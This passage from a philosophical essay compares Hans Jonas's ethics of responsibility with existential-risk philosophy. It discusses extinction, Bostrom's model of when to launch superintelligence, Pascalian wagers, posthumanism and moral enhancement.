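The reading on which Jonas's duty is firmer also casts doubt on whether he can remain neutral about the goodness of human life. In a passage that Toya quotes, Jonas says that even the capacity for "antivalue" makes being preferable to nothingness. This seems to assume that no amount of suffering could be worse than nothingness. Even if the possibility of value is a reason for something to exist, that something has to be humanity only if human joys and goodness outweigh human suffering and evil. Jonas could reply that only humans can bear responsibility, but he would then need to explain why responsibility is worth having no matter how much suffering and evil come with it.

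Jonas's moral psychology, his account of the feelings that make people receptive to duty, is more persuasive. Parents feel responsible for a child partly because they brought it into the world without being able to ask the child first. Jonas saw something like impersonal guilt in this, and the feeling can plausibly widen into concern for human beings in general. Debates about happy lives and final value leave much of this out. It is uncertain how far the feeling can extend, since parents love a particular child and nobody can know a particular person who will live in ten thousand years.

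### Futures that might be worse than extinction

The hardest cases for Jonas are those in which humanity survives but life is terrible. Loewe approaches them through the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Who comes to exist depends on which sperm fertilizes which egg, and therefore on when and with whom people have children. A large change in energy policy alters millions of conceptions, and after a couple of centuries everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose that one generation uses up its resources and leaves its remote descendants poor, though their lives are still worth living. They cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think the policy was wrong.

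Jonas seems able to explain why the policy is wrong without identifying anyone it harmed, because he bases the duty on the idea of Man. The policy violates that duty if it leaves people below the level of genuine human life. Loewe finds this explanation implausible, because people who enjoy their lives at all would gladly forgive a breach of duty to which they owe their existence. But a wrong is still a wrong after it has been forgiven, so Jonas appears to have the stronger argument here.

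In Loewe's other case, which is more damaging, using resources moderately would condemn everyone to permanent, unrelieved pain after 200 years, while using them recklessly would end human life in 200 years. Loewe thinks it reasonable to choose extinction, since people in such pain would prefer never to have existed. He argues that Jonas must choose survival. Jonas held that the duty that humanity exist comes before any duty about how it exists, and that a pessimist who foresees miserable conditions must not prejudge whether future generations could bear them.

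The obvious reply is that the imperative protects *genuine* human life, and Loewe himself places the earthly hell far below that standard. If so, neither policy allows genuine human life to continue, and both violate the imperative as Jonas worded it. Loewe's conclusion follows only if bare existence takes priority when genuine human life is impossible. Some of Jonas's remarks support that priority, but de Oliveira quotes another in which the idea of Man is the basis both for why there should be human beings and for how they should be. Since Jonas rejected gambling with humanity's essence as well as its existence, he probably did not think that keeping tormented bodies alive would fulfil the duty. He might still have chosen the hell if its inhabitants' descendants had some chance of recovering their freedom.

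The reply therefore excludes futures in which pain always prevents people from thinking or choosing, or in which drugs or genetic engineering keep them docile and content. It does not exclude a future in which everyone is hungry, in chronic pain, and wishes never to have existed, but parents still look after their children and people still keep or break their promises. These people are free and responsible, so their lives are genuinely human in Jonas's sense. He would have to prefer such a future to extinction, even if it never improved. Its inhabitants could not permissibly choose extinction either, because Jonas denies that humanity has a right to suicide.

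A total view implies the opposite. If these lives contain more bad than good, their total value is below zero, extinction would be better, and a trillion such people would be a million times worse than a million. If happiness is all that counts, the docile population might even be a success. On a total view, survival is worth securing only when the lives that follow are good enough, so it cannot be an unconditional duty.

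Jonas's unconditional duty also raises the question of what people may do to enforce it. Loewe imagines that the last few humans have read David Benatar, a philosopher who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and have decided not to have children. Jonas says that the duty to reproduce belongs to humanity and not necessarily to each individual. But he addresses his ethics to politics, and Loewe infers that a government would have to force these people to have children if there were no other way to continue the species. Jonas could object that coercion destroys the freedom he wants to preserve. This objection would rule out permanent coercion, but perhaps not the coercion of one generation whose children would then be free. The total view does not obviously avoid the problem, since it gives a reason to press people into having more children even when survival is not in doubt.

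Loewe prefers a Kantian alternative, in which people have duties to whoever will exist but no duty to make sure that somebody does. A generation still may not ruin the planet for its successors. If Anna's choices made it impossible for Ben's generation to have children, she would violate Ben's autonomy, even though the children would never exist to be wronged. This argument applies only to extinction that some people impose on others, and Loewe accepts that a last generation that freely decided to have no children would do no wrong.

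## What may be risked, and whether posthumans would count as survival

Policymakers usually choose between actions that make extinction more or less likely, not between certain survival and certain extinction. Jonas and the philosophers of existential risk can give opposite advice on these choices.

### A technology with a 1 per cent chance of extinction

Suppose that a new technology has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity and otherwise makes the whole future more valuable by a fraction *g*, so that *g* = 0.05 means a future 5 per cent better. Suppose also that humanity faces no other danger. Neither Jonas nor Bostrom discusses this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their rules.

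If the future is worth 1 without the technology, its expected value with the technology is 0.99(1 + *g*), which exceeds 1 when *g* is above about 1.01 per cent. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore accept the technology if it would improve the future by 2 per cent. Jonas forbids it however large *g* is, because he holds that nobody may stake humanity's existence.

Refusing the technology is right under maxipok, as it is for Jonas, but only because refusing makes an acceptable outcome certain, while accepting makes it 99 per cent likely. The size of *g* makes no difference as long as the future without the technology counts as acceptable.

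Now suppose that refusing the technology is also dangerous, because other threats have a 3 per cent chance of ending humanity and the technology would cut that to 0.5 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving is 97 per cent without the technology and 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5 per cent, with it. Under maxipok, the technology is now the better choice even if *g* is zero.

Disputes about advanced AI have this second form. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delaying superhuman AI gives people more time to make it safe, but also leaves them exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), it is best to launch once another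 year of safety work would improve the odds no more than a year of other dangers would worsen them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Jonas's ban is harder to apply when humanity is in danger whatever people do. Suppose a technology could itself end humanity but would roughly halve the overall risk of extinction. The ban rules out this technology if it prohibits starting anything that could end humanity, but allows it if the ban requires people to keep humanity going. The second reading fits the purpose of his imperative better, and he was mainly objecting to ventures that aim at improvement rather than rescue. But this reading replaces an absolute ban with a comparison of probabilities, and Jonas doubted that anyone could calculate the long-range effects of technology reliably enough to make one.

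### Pascal's Wager and finite losses

The political theorist Matthew Rendall defends Jonas's caution on consequentialist grounds. In a draft workshop paper on climate change, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), he compares Jonas's caution with Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite bliss outweighs any finite loss.

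The well-known problem with Pascal's wager is that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value. In an example Rendall borrows from the philosopher Alan Hájek, someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger might still end up believing in God, so going for the hamburger also has infinite expected value. Infinite losses cause the same problem. Burning more fossil fuel might destroy humanity, but cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, the rise of militarist governments and a nuclear war. If extinction were infinitely bad, both policies would be infinitely bad in expectation, and nobody could choose between them.

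Rendall replies that extinction would be an enormous loss but a finite one, so probabilities still matter. High emissions are much more likely than low ones to cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to cut emissions.

He also explains why acting on a forecast that is probably wrong can make sense. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of a house burning down at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the first adviser is 60 per cent likely to be right. Full insurance costs $200 a year and would pay an extra $500,000 after a fire. The insurance is worth only $50 a year on the first adviser's figure, but about $230 when averaged over both advisers, so the owner should buy it. The same reasoning supports Jonas's preference for the prophecy of doom.

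Rendall concludes that consequentialists should adopt Jonas's imperative as a decision rule. People who calculate the expected value of each apocalyptic gamble may take some too lightly, so they will do better over time by ruling out all such gambles.

This supports Jonas's policy but not his reason for it. If extinction is a finite loss, a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough risk of it, and in the first version of the invented case a gain of 1.01 per cent would be enough. A consequentialist who trusted those figures would have to explain why the rule should still apply. In *Hans Jonas e il tramonto dell'uomo*, Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo quote a passage in which Jonas sets an infinite loss against chances of finite gains. He thought this danger could not be weighed at all, so he can avoid Pascal's difficulty by treating the ban as a limit on what people may do rather than as the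 result of a calculation.

He would then need to say which risks the ban covers, since almost any action has some imaginable path to disaster. In an example Rendall adapts from Jon Elster, television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens. Rendall would limit the ban to a few dangers, such as climate change and nuclear war, where there is good reason to think acting is more dangerous than holding back. He warns that Jonas's wish to protect the essence of man as well as human existence could make the ban much broader. He also accepts that the list may grow. If technology made existential risks common, he thinks, the fault might lie with technological development rather than the rule.

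### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) discusses a far larger gamble than the one in the invented case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when it would be best to launch AI that greatly surpasses human abilities, considering only the interests of people already alive. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

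In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it produces medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching immediately raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

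This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, although some of them would die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive do best to wait about nine years and launch when the risk is still about 19 per cent. In his more detailed models, it is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He does not recommend a particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

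Jonas would reject all of these gambles because the comparison with surgery does not hold for humanity as a whole. A patient with a fatal heart condition risks a life that is already ending. Individual people are in that position, but humanity can continue while each of its members dies. A launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone would risk all later generations to lengthen the lives of one. Jonas also wrote of mortality as both a burden and a blessing.

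Most longtermists would have the same complaint. Bostrom's 97 per cent leaves out everyone who might live in the future, a question he reserves for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper showed how, once future generations count, even very long delays could be best if the delays lower existential risk. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his describes the focus on existing people as one possible component of a more plausible view, not the view he would endorse overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls this abhorrent in present circumstances.

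The extinction risk that the 2026 model accepts depends heavily on whose losses count, so the model does not show that existential risk philosophy accepts a 97 per cent chance of extinction. When future generations count, Bostrom and Jonas both have strong reasons to wait. But a longtermist could still launch once waiting had become more dangerous, and Jonas's ban does not clearly permit that.

### Humans who never become posthuman

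The disagreement about risk depends on what counts as survival, and Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential catastrophes shows that this may be unclear. The classification resembles his 2013 version, but it refers to posthumanity where the later one refers to technological maturity. By posthumanity, Bostrom means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. A "crunch" is a future in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In this classification, permanently failing to become posthuman is itself a catastrophe, although becoming posthuman is not enough to avoid one.

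This changes the conclusion about the 1 per cent technology. If it is the only way to become posthuman, and refusing it would make that impossible for ever, then refusal makes an existential catastrophe certain, even if humanity goes on to live in peace for a billion years. Under maxipok, using the technology would be preferable at any risk of extinction below 100 per cent, provided success really led to an acceptable future. Bostrom could answer that maxipok is only a rule of thumb, and that a postponement is not a permanent refusal. Still, his concept of existential risk can imply that we should endanger human beings for the sake of what they might become.

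Jonas starts from the opposite judgement. In the passage about infinite loss, he says that humanity is already whole and needs no future to redeem it. A future in which people stay human and keep their freedom and responsibility preserves everything his imperative protects. Trying to improve human nature may destroy what people have a duty to keep. A German version of the same essay, *Hans Jonas und die Überwindung des Menschen* (2017), quotes his warning that *Homo faber*, man the maker, is turning his art on himself and preparing to remake the maker of everything else.

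In *The Precipice*, Ord says that "humanity" should cover *Homo sapiens* and any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. He gives humanity a special place because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. This is very close to Jonas's claim that only humans can bear responsibility, but Ord concludes that a successor with the same ability would also count.

### Would a responsible posthuman be enough?

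Ord's conclusion suggests a reply to Jonas. On one interpretation, the idea of Man is simply the idea of a being capable of responsibility. If so, a posthuman who could bear responsibility would embody it, and the duty would be fulfilled even though the species had changed. Runge's humanist longtermism could also allow for such a successor, if it descended from humans.

Two studies of Jonas give reasons to doubt this. Hauskeller and Coyne (2019), in *Hans Jonas, Transhumanism, and What It Means to Live a "Genuine Human Life"*, explain genuine human life through two of his concepts, the human condition and the idea of Man. They argue that radical enhancement could compromise both, which leaves room for enhancements that would not. Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo go further, arguing that deliberately modifying human nature means a metaphysical break with man's essence, which includes vulnerability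 and mortality. They concede that genetic self-transformation might increase individual autonomy, but think it would still endanger what gives human beings their dignity.

Jonas's account of life supports their reading. He held that metabolism makes an organism free and needy at once, and that life is mortal because it is life. A person with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would fit this account, since they would still eat, could still die, and could still have children who needed care. A mind running on a computer has no metabolism, so Jonas might deny that it was alive at all, however responsibly it behaved. Bostrom's highest estimates of the future's value depend on minds of this kind, so Jonas might not count most of that value as human survival.

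But Jonas thought that people's image of man changes throughout history. In another passage that Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo quote, he says the important thing now is to keep open the horizon of possibilities, not to perpetuate one image. He ties that horizon to the existence of the species. His argument for the duty depends only on responsibility, though, and it is hard to see why it would exclude a being who could recognise a claim and either act on it or culpably refuse.

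Jonas's better objection concerns how people would produce posthumans. He held that it is unjust to act on others when one cannot be called to account for it. Someone whose designers are long dead can accuse them but cannot get an answer or compensation. Jonas applied this objection to attempts at redesign, but not to the prevention of hereditary defects. He described redesign as the power of people now living over those who come after them, and as the future slavery of the living to the dead.

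Bostrom has answered that if enhanced people wanted to become less intelligent or less healthy, they would have the means to do so. Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo reply that genetic changes are irreversible and have unpredictable effects. But beings with far more advanced technology might be able to reverse them. A greater danger is the one Jonas feared, that makers could design people to be content with the changes, so that they would not want to reverse them even if they could.

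Even so, this objection concerns what people may do to their descendants, and does not show that the descendants would fail to count as survivors. The ban on wagers partly makes up for this, because it also covers man's essence, and nobody could know in advance that a redesigned being would be capable of responsibility. But the ban applies most clearly when everybody changes. If a few people chose enhancement while a large population stayed unchanged, a failure would harm the enhanced and their children without ending genuine human life.

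### Altering people in order to save them

Jonas wants to protect both humanity's existence and its essence, and these aims conflict most sharply when someone proposes to secure humanity's existence by changing its essence. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality has not kept pace with the power of modern technology. They propose research into biological changes that would make people more altruistic or more just, which they call moral enhancement, to reduce the danger of catastrophes such as nuclear war and climate change.

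Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, uses Jonas to criticise this proposal, assuming for the sake of argument that it is feasible. He thinks Persson and Savulescu misunderstand the danger. How likely a state is to use nuclear weapons, for example, depends on the military systems that contain them as well as on the motives of individuals. The ecological crisis is also more complex than they suppose. Better people in the same systems might therefore do much of the same damage.

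Coyne also holds that more is at stake in moral enhancement than its supporters admit. John-Stewart Gordon has argued that Jonas's theory of responsibility could justify a state programme of moral enhancement. Coyne replies that Gordon overlooks Jonas's essays on bioethics, which build on the theory and rule out such a programme.

Gordon's view has some force, because Jonas did call the existence of humanity the first duty. Whether a treatment would satisfy the imperative depends on its effects. A treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy responsibility, since a responsible agent must be able to refuse. But if it only made people slightly more sympathetic, they would still be free to act badly, as they are after a good upbringing. Jonas could object to this milder treatment only on the grounds that it gives a government power over its citizens' characters and could be an irreversible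 mistake.

Maxipok initially applies the same test to both kinds of treatment, which is whether the treatment lowers the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of a permanently ruined future. A population incapable of wrongdoing might well be such a future, so maxipok could reject that treatment too. But maxipok would permit a treatment that put human freedom in some danger if it reduced the risk of extinction enough, and Jonas's ban would not.

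### Should the study of extinction wait for agreement about the future?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at research centres for existential risk, object in *Democratising Risk* (2021) to grouping extinction with the loss of a posthuman future. They point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable, fair human life without major technological progress. They doubt that many people would think these equally bad.

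They propose four separate fields, which would study what could kill the human species, what could cause a global catastrophe, whether extinction is good or bad, and the merits of different kinds of society. Scientists could then investigate the causes of extinction without first deciding which futures are best, and could concentrate on existing human beings, who can say what they want. Separating the fields would also prevent some confusion, such as when journalists repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of existential risk as a chance of extinction.

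Ord's answer would be to make humanity safe first and leave the rest to the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can recognise a threat to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. Protecting every option is not a neutral aim either, because no one wants to keep the option of a permanent dystopia. They accept that some risks, such as an asteroid strike, would remove many plausibly good options at once. Ord's answer is therefore strong for extinction but much weaker for a crunch, where people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

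Longtermists can reply that dividing up the research does not remove the need to choose. A government deciding about the 1 per cent technology still has to compare a risk of extinction with other losses, and Cremer and Kemp accept that judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires some debate about values. Biology also cannot settle every question about extinction. If *Homo sapiens* gradually gave way to enhanced descendants, a biologist could report that the species had ended, but not whether anyone should have prevented it.

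Jonas could not fully accept the separation, because his imperative protects genuine human life, which involves judging which futures are acceptable. But his judgement requires less agreement than Bostrom's, because people who disagree about whether humanity should ever become posthuman can still agree that it should remain free and responsible enough to decide.
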